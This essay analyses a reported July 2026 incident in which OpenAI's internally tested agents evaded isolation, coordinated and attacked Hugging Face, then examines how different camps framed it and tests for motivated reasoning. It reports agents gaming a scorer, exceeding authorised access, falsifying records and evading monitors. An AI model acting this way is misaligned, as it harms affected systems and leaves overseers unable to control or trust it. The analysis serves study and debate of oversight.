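The American review of frontier models covered products that companies were about to release. In July 2026, while officials were still writing the review's framework, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into another company's systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Developers, sceptics, campaigners and officials all had to explain the same facts, so it is easier to see how each group fits evidence to its own framing.

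### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of how well several of the company's models could hack. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. They were trying to cheat on the test, and METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how an automated scorer would judge them. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release was behind most of the attack. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data, and the cheating did not improve the agents' scores.

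OpenAI had warnings before the break-in, starting in late May, about six weeks earlier, when an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI began responding to a security breach on 5 July, then fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests within days. The leaders of that response did not know that the agents were cooperating. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

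OpenAI's staff detected the problem at least twice before the break-in, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand it. So a high chance of detection did not mean a high chance of timely warning (q).

METR's investigation was independent but narrow. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the company's safeguards or its response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes largely from OpenAI. Official inquiries may add to that account. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal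 Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's.

### A warning or a security failure

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei made it one of his two reasons for pacing. He says it was not one company's failure, since similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

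In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, compares the attack with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover. The comparison shows how much the behaviour had changed, but two examples are not enough to establish how fast it is changing, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The conditions also differed from ordinary use, because OpenAI had run the test without many of its usual safeguards.

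Many security specialists see those missing safeguards as the main explanation for the incident. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found the attack "noisy, old-school, and stoppable". Nguyen and colleagues call the incident a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. OpenAI's own experiments support this explanation. Adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same test.

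Weak safeguards allowed the agents to get out, but they don't explain why the agents tried. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. It also found that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. A company that improved only its safeguards would still be training models to look for ways around them.

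Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept part of each explanation. They see the incident as mainly a security matter and say that known methods of control, which limit what an AI system can do whatever its goals, would have prevented it. But they do not think anyone has solved how to control more capable agents, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. The AI Futures Project had argued before the incident that control without alignment would not be enough. OpenAI's experiments support Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about control for the models of July 2026, but they cannot show whether the same safeguards would hold against models that are much better at hacking.

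### Confirmation and the language of rogue minds

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe saw the attack as confirmation. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, described it as the latest in "an increasingly concerning series". Pueyo writes in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* that it was "exactly what doomers predicted" and that their other predictions are therefore more likely to come true. A successful prediction does make a theory more credible, but the prediction he describes is that an AI model would escape because such models are impossible to stop. These agents escaped from a test that lacked safeguards OpenAI already had, so the incident confirms that models will try to escape and sometimes succeed, but it doesn't confirm that people cannot stop them.

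The small amount of damage is an equally weak reason for comfort. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander (2026) criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for finding it reassuring, comparing this to judging a hurricane mild because its outermost cloud brought only light rain. The comparison assumes that worse is coming, which is disputed, but Alexander is right that the first case of a new kind of harm is a poor guide to the worst one.

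In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in Noema magazine, Archer and Suhendra (2026) deny, mainly on philosophical grounds, that the incident is evidence of rogue AI. They argue that a truly general intelligence would question its plan when its instructions led somewhere absurd, whereas language models can only extend an existing "plot". The transcripts that OpenAI published are awkward for this argument, because one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others refused to take part. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these agents were also just extending a plot, but then it is hard to see what an agent could write that would count against their theory. The owner of a hacked server also has the same problem whether or not the attacker is truly intelligent.

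Other critics object mainly to the vocabulary. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complains that phrases such as "rogue agency" misdirect public concern and derail regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a similar complaint by consciousness researcher Anil Seth about a podcaster's description of "secret AI civilizations". For Nguyen and colleagues, the practical danger is that investigators who ask why the model misbehaved may overlook the managers who decided how to test it. That is a good reason for investigators to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the next attack will be worse. Seth himself agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things".

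Some people also thought the incident was advertising. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who called it "a marketing pitch" and replies that the police were involved. The order of events is stronger evidence against this reading, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

### What people had said beforehand

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, claims foresight after the event, but the institute's earlier work supports the claim. In April and June 2025, the institute ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The exercises were not forecasts, but their setting and the weakness they identified matched those of the incident, which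 happened more than a year later.

There had also been real incidents. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) recounts that by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of Anthropic's test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. Anthropic disclosed this in a 244-page document that few policymakers noticed. METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

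The camps' own earlier statements are less specific:

| | Position before July 2026 | Right about the kind of event? | Right about the timing? | Right about the severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI companies need stronger security (2023), and the government should test models for loss of control (June 2026) | Broadly | Gave no date | Gave no estimate for a first incident |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence would pursue goals nobody intended and cause human extinction (2025) | Partly | Gave no date | Not tested, since these agents were far weaker |
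| Kapoor and Narayanan | People can keep control of AI without drastic policies, and will filter out misaligned systems (2025) | No | Gave no date | Yes, in that the harm was small |

Kapoor and Narayanan have acknowledged that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also claim to have been right that AI progress would be continuous, and point out that agents misbehaved visibly and clumsily while they were still far from able to cause serious harm. This is fair for the known cases, but people are more likely to catch clumsy agents. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small falsifications of what an agent had done. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Cotra warns that later ones could try to fool human investigators.

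Cotra's account is the most useful on severity because she studies AI misbehaviour for a living and lists what she got wrong. When she began her investigation, she took the danger seriously and already knew that an attack had happened, but she still underestimated what the agents had done. She assumed that a few had escaped separately and wanted the answers to the test. She did not expect hundreds to cooperate, risk failing their own tasks for the group, or research ways of altering their records.

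### Hindsight bias

Other commentators found the incident much less surprising. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected something like this. Alexander calls it "the world's most predictable thing" and is baffled that Altman seemed shaken. Both may be right, but people are bad at remembering how likely an event seemed before it happened, a tendency known as hindsight bias.

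Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group was not told how the war ended, and four other groups were each told a different outcome. The first group gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. The first group gave a Gurkha victory about 21%, while those told that the Gurkhas had won gave it about 38%. Since the groups were told contradictory endings, the real history cannot explain why each ending seemed more likely to the people who believed it.

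In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending too likely, so trying to ignore it did not remove the bias. He also found that knowing the ending changed which details of the story people considered relevant. Similarly, once people know that agents attacked Hugging Face, they pick out the earlier escapes and automated hacks from everything else that happened in AI that year, and the surprise in July looks like part of a trend.

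The alert of 27 June looks decisive now, but it is hard to judge the OpenAI staff who dismissed it without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring after the attack, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, so the system may not recognise the next attack.

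Hindsight bias is a reason to trust the institute's exercises and Anthropic's April disclosure, whose dates are on record, over anyone's memory of having expected the incident, but it does not show that the incident was unforeseeable.

### Predicting an event and accommodating it

A theory predicts an event if its supporters gave the event a high probability beforehand. It accommodates the event if they can only explain it afterwards. Accommodation is weaker evidence because people who already know the facts can adjust their explanation to fit. The likelihood ratio from Yudkowsky's Ponzi scheme example expresses the difference:

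P(attack | theory A) / P(attack | theory B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2025 one analyst expected models to misbehave and gave an attack like this a 60% chance by the end of 2026. A second analyst trusted companies' precautions and gave it 10%. The attack multiplies the odds of the first analyst's theory over the second's by six. A third analyst, who was not worried about models' goals but thought AI companies were careless about security, also gave it 60%. Because the first and third analysts gave the same probability, the attack alone is no reason to prefer either one's theory.

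The attack supports both people who expected models to cheat and people who expected companies to contain them badly, and it counts against those who trusted ordinary precautions. It does little to settle whether alignment or security is the deeper problem, since it required a failure of both. Critics of rogue-mind metaphors had no particular reason to expect either an attack or a summer without one, so the incident is consistent with their view but doesn't support it. The same standard applies to those who say the attack confirms their view. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making claims that no evidence could refute. The attack supports those claims only to the extent that well-behaved agents would have counted against them.

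AISI and others had measured models' hacking skill, so the trend framing gave people good reason to expect that models would soon be able to break out of a test, but it did not show whether they would try. The feedback framing fits the details better. Agents shared discoveries, which attracted more agents, who made more discoveries, and together they achieved things that METR thinks none could have achieved alone. This resembles a dragon king, in which a distinct mechanism turns small failures into a large one, and early signs of the mechanism were visible in May. But Cotra's surprise suggests that even specialists had not been watching for it, so the feedback framing mostly explains the incident after the fact. The incident also provides no evidence for the feedback loop that worries Amodei most, in which AI speeds up AI research.

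People who stress surprise can point to the scale of the cooperation, but it is harder to use as an argument against safeguards. Some of the measures that would have helped did not require anyone to foresee the form of the attack. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they can intervene before they understand the problem. Toner also wants governments to look inside the companies, perhaps by putting each company's best internal models through the tests now done before a release, every few months. That would be useful whether the next failure comes from a model's goals or from a badly secured test.

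Amodei and Cotra have since made forecasts that will be better evidence than anything they said about the events of July. Amodei warned of an internet takeover in 2027, and Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden presence inside an AI company by about the end of February. Both forecasts are about what agents could do, so a year without either event would not refute them. Testing them would require developers to let outsiders measure those abilities in their unreleased models.

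## Tests for telling honest framing from motivated rhetoric

Forecasts like Amodei's and Cotra's take months or years to check. In the meantime, listeners often judge a claim about predictability by who gains from it. They say that a company calls AI progress smooth because it wants to keep building, and that a campaigner calls disaster certain because they want donations. Such suspicions are sometimes right. People in every camp can engage in motivated reasoning, weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they already want. But anyone can accuse anyone of it, so an accusation needs better support than the fact that somebody gains.

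### True claims and self-chosen camps

A motivated claim may still be true, and rejecting it merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An electrician who earns money from rewiring houses has a motive to call the wiring dangerous, but a second electrician can check it. Motive matters more when nobody else can check, as with a developer's unpublished test results. Listeners then have to rely on the speaker's word, and a motive is a reason to give that word less weight, though not to believe the opposite.

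People's framing may also match their camp's policy because they joined the camp their beliefs supported. A researcher who decides that superintelligence would be lethal may leave her job for a campaign, and one who thinks the risks are manageable may join an AI company. Each then describes AI in a way that suits the employer, but held that belief before taking the job.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto-like text from each of three groups. MIRI pictured a lethal superintelligence and called for international controls, while Andreessen pictured abundance and opposed regulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute focused on present injustices and wanted communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such pictures narrow the range of policies people consider. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from the texts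 whether the writers started with the picture or the policy.

### Experiments on motivated reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and don't notice that they would have searched differently if they had wanted another one. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity". A motivated speaker is therefore usually not lying, and may have good arguments.

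In one of Kunda's studies, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risk as serious. Men presumably had similar general beliefs about caffeine, so the personal threat is the most likely explanation.

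Evidence still influences people who don't want to accept it. In a well-known experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found more fault with a study that contradicted them. But when they had read only one study, and before they saw a list of criticisms, both groups shifted toward its conclusion. Other experiments showed that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others, but only if they know this before they see the evidence.

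Expertise may not help. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional experiment. Some read that it tested a skin cream, others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers chose the numbers so that the obvious shortcuts led to the wrong answer. As an invented example, suppose 200 of 300 people who used a cream got better, as did 80 of 100 people who didn't use it. The 200 stands out, but the recovery rate was 67% with the cream and 80% without it.

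59% of the participants answered wrongly. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the handgun ban problem, people of all abilities did better when the right answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people who were poor with numbers and 45 points for people who were good with them. Their explanation is that partisans who are good with numbers do the arithmetic only when they dislike the quick answer.

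The finding about skill is well known but disputed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* calls the science "hardly settled" and lists four studies that did not find such effects. It adds a fifth, by Stagnaro and colleagues in 2023, which took account of objections to earlier replications and did not find them either.

A deeper objection applies to much of the field. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that an experimenter who switches a study's conclusion changes both whether readers will like it and how well it fits what they already believed. Kunda had conceded that prior beliefs, rather than motivation, could explain many of the results she reviewed.

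A calculation shows how strong the effect of prior beliefs can be. Two readers agree that half of all studies of some AI danger are sound. A sound study reports the truth, and a flawed one reports danger half the time, whatever the truth is. One reader thinks the danger is 90% likely to be real and the other thinks 10%. A new study then reports danger. The first reader should consider it sound with probability

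(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

and the same sum gives the second reader 0.17. Each will think the other is making excuses, though neither wants any particular answer.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for motivated reasoning by varying the order in which people received information. A rational person who receives two pieces of information should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. In their first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered real ballot measures. Some learned which party's politicians supported a measure before they read a reason for or against it, and others learned this afterwards. The order made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons.

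In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among people who knew their side from the start. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

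This finding matters for AI policy because executives, lobbyists and campaigners argue for a living. The experiment is only a partial guide to them, since the effect was modest and most advocates chose their side, which the participants did not. Still, it suggests that taking a job that requires defending a position can change what people believe about AI, and that what they wrote before taking the job is better evidence than what they have written since.

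### Eight weeks of trying to agree

If motive explained most of the disagreement about AI risk, time and goodwill might reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to reduce it by having people who disagreed work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. It also recruited 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

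Two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical, estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of the people who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

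The size of the initial gap explains part of the failure. To go from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and two months of discussion seldom produce evidence that strong.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and mostly chose ones that would have answers by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected one of its best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

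The groups were much closer on what might happen over the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Both are honest reasons to frame the risk differently, and the project covered probabilities, not policies.

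The Forecasting Research Institute does not rule out other influences. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a highly informative question for both groups. That could reflect sensible deference to well-informed colleagues or a wish to agree with friends. Kahan's theory predicts the second, because one person's opinion about a large risk hardly affects the risk but can make him lose standing in his group.

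Adversarial collaborations often end without the two sides converging, so failure to converge is weak evidence of bad faith. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in these projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, but a related tournament from 2022 has partial results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from that tournament, which had 169 participants. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

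This is weaker evidence for the people who worry about AI than it seems. In the same tournament, both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more than the superforecasters. The experts predicted faster change in both fields but were closer to the truth only on AI. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A good recent record is a reason to trust someone's next short-term forecast, but so far it is little help in judging whose view of catastrophe is right.

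### The six tests

An outsider can use six tests to look for patterns that motivated speakers produce more often than honest ones. An honest speaker can fail any of these tests, and none of this research lets an outsider know what a particular speaker is thinking.

An honest speaker uses the same framing before every audience. Suppose an executive tells investors that AI progress is regular enough to plan around, and in the same month tells legislators that it is too unpredictable to regulate. He probably chose at least one of those descriptions for its effect. When this test wrongly flags a speaker, the reason is usually a difference in emphasis. Investors ask about growth while legislators ask about harm, and a technology can advance at a regular pace yet have unpredictable effects. The first step is therefore to check whether both statements could be true.

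A change in framing should follow a change in the evidence, not in the speaker's interests. A new framing is suspicious if it coincides with a new employer, funder or government but no new finding. Checking this requires dated statements, because hindsight bias distorts people's memories of what they used to think. The test gives a false alarm when evidence and interests change together. For example, a breakthrough can reveal a danger and also put one company so far ahead that it would gain from restrictions on everyone. An unchanged framing can also be motivated, if the speaker has ignored strong evidence against it.

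Claims about AI's benefits and harms should meet the same standard of evidence. Someone who wants measurements before believing AI will cause a disaster should also want them before believing it will cure cancer. A speaker can honestly apply unequal standards when one side has a better track record, as some of AI's benefits do. A reader of the adversarial collaboration asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on AI, and suspected special pleading if it was only on AI. Another reader answered that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, because the historical record favors the opposite prediction. The second reader is right that a speaker can rely on a long argument and still pass the test, but she fails it if she dismisses equally long arguments for conclusions she dislikes.

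A speaker should also say in advance what observations would change her view, with a threshold and a date. The experiments on accountability suggest that the timing matters, since people reason more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. Honest people may fail this test because their view concerns the distant future and has few consequences that can be observed soon. Skilled participants spent eight weeks looking for decisive questions about AI risk and did not find one, so it is fairer to ask what would shift a view somewhat than what would overturn it. An insincere speaker can pass the test by naming something that will never happen.

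The fifth test is whether the speaker still accepts the framing when it supports an unwelcome policy. For example, a trade association might oppose safety rules because nobody can foresee what AI will do. The government then offers the industry 15 years of tax relief, based on a forecast of the jobs AI will create. If the association endorses the forecast, it fails the test, because it has dropped its framing as soon as the framing weakened the case for tax relief. The most common mistake in applying this test is to fail a speaker just for rejecting the unwelcome policy. The association could consistently support the tax relief for another reason while maintaining that nobody can foresee the jobs.

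Finally, people who believe a framing should sometimes act on it even when doing so is expensive. The most informative actions are those that would cost a believer less than a pretender. For example, a developer that says its model is very unlikely to cause a disaster could accept unlimited liability for one. The expected cost is small if the developer believes its own claim and large if it privately expects trouble. This test can wrongly flag sincere actors who cannot afford to act, such as a start-up that would go bankrupt if it delayed a product, and those whose beliefs call for no sacrifice. Insincere actors can also pass it, because publicity can repay the cost of an expensive gesture.

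An honest speaker is quite likely to fail at least one of the six tests. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. A critic who searches until he finds a failure will therefore find one in nearly half of the honest speakers he examines, so he should also report the tests each speaker passed.

### How much a failed test is worth

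The likelihood ratio, which earlier helped to compare theories about the attack on Hugging Face, also works for motives: it multiplies the odds that a speaker is motivated. Here a motivated speaker is one who would have adopted whichever framing served her. Start from even odds. Suppose that 90% of motivated speakers have a framing that suits their interest, and that 60% of honest speakers do too, because people tend to join the camp they agree with. Suppose also that 50% of motivated speakers at some point switch framing in step with their interest and without new evidence, and that 10% of honest ones appear to. The numbers are invented, but they show how differently the two kinds of evidence count:

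| Evidence | If motivated | If honest | Ratio | Probability of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The framing suits the speaker's interest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| A switch tracks interest without new evidence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Both, if independent | 0.45 | 0.06 | 7.5 | 0.88 |

The most common accusation in AI policy is that a speaker's view is convenient. Even when this is true, it raises the probability that the speaker's rhetoric is motivated only from 0.50 to 0.60. The increase is small because honest people often hold convenient views too, since they tend to choose roles that suit what they already believe.

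The combined figure of 0.88 is right only if the critic learned separately that the speaker's framing matches her interest, for instance from the framing she held before her interests changed. If he knows only that she switched to a framing that suits her interest, he should stay at 0.83, because the switch already includes the match and counting both would use one fact twice.

Evidence can also count in a speaker's favour. If 50% of honest speakers and 20% of motivated ones would take some action against their own interests, then a speaker taking it multiplies the odds that they are motivated by 0.4. If the probability that they are motivated was 0.88, it falls to 0.75.

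The starting odds matter as much as the tests. A critic who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an ally is motivated, and an 80% chance that an opponent is, can see the same conduct in both and end up at 65% and 97%. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan warns that the research should make people humble, unless they notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them. The simplest safeguard is to use the same starting odds for every camp.

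Even a high probability of motive does not make the claim false. Suppose an honest speaker would warn of a danger with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not, while a motivated speaker would warn either way. A warning from someone known to be honest multiplies the odds of danger by 4. If the chance that she is motivated is 0.88, her warning multiplies them by

(0.88 + 0.12 × 0.8) / (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.2) ≈ 1.08

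Her word is now almost worthless as evidence, but the ratio never falls below 1, so listeners should not be less worried than before she spoke. They should look for evidence that does not depend on her.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Institutions can reduce the need to judge motives by dividing the work of assessing a risk, so that nobody with a stake controls both the scenario and the risk estimate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a division for frontier AI. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

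Their model is an exercise that the American government already runs. Its terrorism insurance programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In the 2024 version, a car bomb explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario specifies the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. Insurers must estimate property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

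Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Scenario writers move events from the last group into the middle one, where underwriters can work on them. In the simplest version of the mathematics, catastrophes of some kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and each causes a loss Z, so that

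expected yearly loss = λ × average of Z

If underwriters judge that a certain kind of AI disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $50 billion on average, the expected loss is $250 million a year. An analyst who used only the historical record would estimate the loss at zero.

Separating the people who write scenarios from the underwriters who judge their probability limits bias in both directions. A writer who wants to alarm people cannot decide how probable a terrifying story is, and an underwriter who would prefer calm cannot leave it out. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the two groups must stay independent and study several kinds of risk in parallel, and that scenarios should explain what causes each step and what might have prevented it. A camp that believes in feedback loops would have to describe the loop in enough detail for an outsider to price the risk. *We Don't Need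 to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run the terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The method has limits, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It cannot remove what they call deep ambiguity, because some dangers will remain unimagined however many scenarios a team writes. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also have no meaningful price. Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Somebody must also appoint the writers and choose which scenarios go to the underwriters, and a camp that controlled those choices could bias the result. Underwriters are not necessarily neutral either, since an insurer that sells AI cover may gain from a high estimate.

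The hardest part is estimating the probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely it is to go off. For AI, the likelihood is what the camps dispute most, and underwriters have no better record of AI catastrophes than anyone else. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides this. In its example, an observer can confirm that one face of a die has a star, and three more faces might have one. The chance of rolling a star is therefore at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. If underwriters reported a range like this, readers could see how much of an estimate came from knowledge. Underwriters could also start by estimating losses, as in the Atlanta exercise, since people who disagree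 about how likely a disaster is may still agree about what it would destroy.

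## The tests applied to the cases

Until institutions divide the work in this way, readers have to judge the camps by their publications and actions. The table applies the six tests to eight actors. Each entry describes the public record, not anyone's character, and "cannot be judged" means the record has too little evidence to decide. Pause campaigners have two rows because MIRI and the AI Futures Project argue too differently to share one.

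| Actor | Same framing for every audience | Changes follow evidence | Same standard for benefits and harms | States what would change its view | Accepts unwelcome implications | Acts at a cost to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Not met | Mixed | Mixed |
| Anthropic | Met | Mixed | Mixed | Not met | Mixed | Mixed |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Met | Met | Met | Mixed | Mixed | Cannot be judged |
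| MIRI | Met | Cannot be judged | Met | Not met | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| AI Futures Project | Met | Met | Met | Mixed | Met | Cannot be judged |
| Supporters of the moratorium on state laws | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Mixed | Not met | Not met | Cannot be judged |
| European Commission | Mixed | Cannot be judged | Mixed | Not met | Not met | Cannot be judged |
| US administration | Not met | Mixed | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged | Mixed | Cannot be judged |

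No actor fully meets the fourth test. The sixth test gives no result for six of the eight actors, mostly because academics, campaigners and officials seldom have to give up much to act on their beliefs.

The number of failures in a row is a poor guide to honesty. If each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, an honest actor fails two or more of the six with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ − 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.11

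Among eight honest actors, about one would fail by bad luck, and the table shows two failures. The tests also favour small groups whose main work is publishing forecasts over large organisations with several spokespeople and thousands of decisions on record.

### OpenAI

The strongest evidence of motive is that Altman proposed licences in 2023 but opposed prior approval in 2025. He cited no evidence that the danger had shrunk.

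The strongest evidence of honest judgment is Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models is getting weaker. A company gains little by telling customers and regulators this. OpenAI had also raised the possibility of a slowdown before it called for one in September, so it did not invent the idea to repair its reputation. *AI progress and recommendations*, which OpenAI published before the attack on Hugging Face, said that safety research could help the world decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as recursive self-improvement came closer.

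OpenAI fails the fourth test. Pachocki promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he doesn't say what measurement would show that this is needed.

OpenAI's conduct in September supports both readings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the company's researchers were running more experiments each in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Pachocki's explanation is that OpenAI has to keep up with its rivals. This is plausible, but a company that never intended to slow down could say the same.

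Altman's audience and his company's interests explain his change in 2025 better than evidence about AI does. His change in 2026 followed real evidence, though it also suited OpenAI.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has given investors much the same warning as it gave senators. In its share filing, the company warned of a possibly uninsurable catastrophe, even though this could discourage people from investing.

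Amodei also described the feedback loop well before it became his reason for pacing. In "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay from January 2026, he wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its successors without people. Quartz read the essay partly as a "positioning statement". That charge of convenience is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain why he made the same forecast before and after the share sale.

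Amodei accepts some conclusions that a company would dislike. In his June essay, he suggested that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could pay for income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. In November he wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability for carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes that passage and agrees with it.

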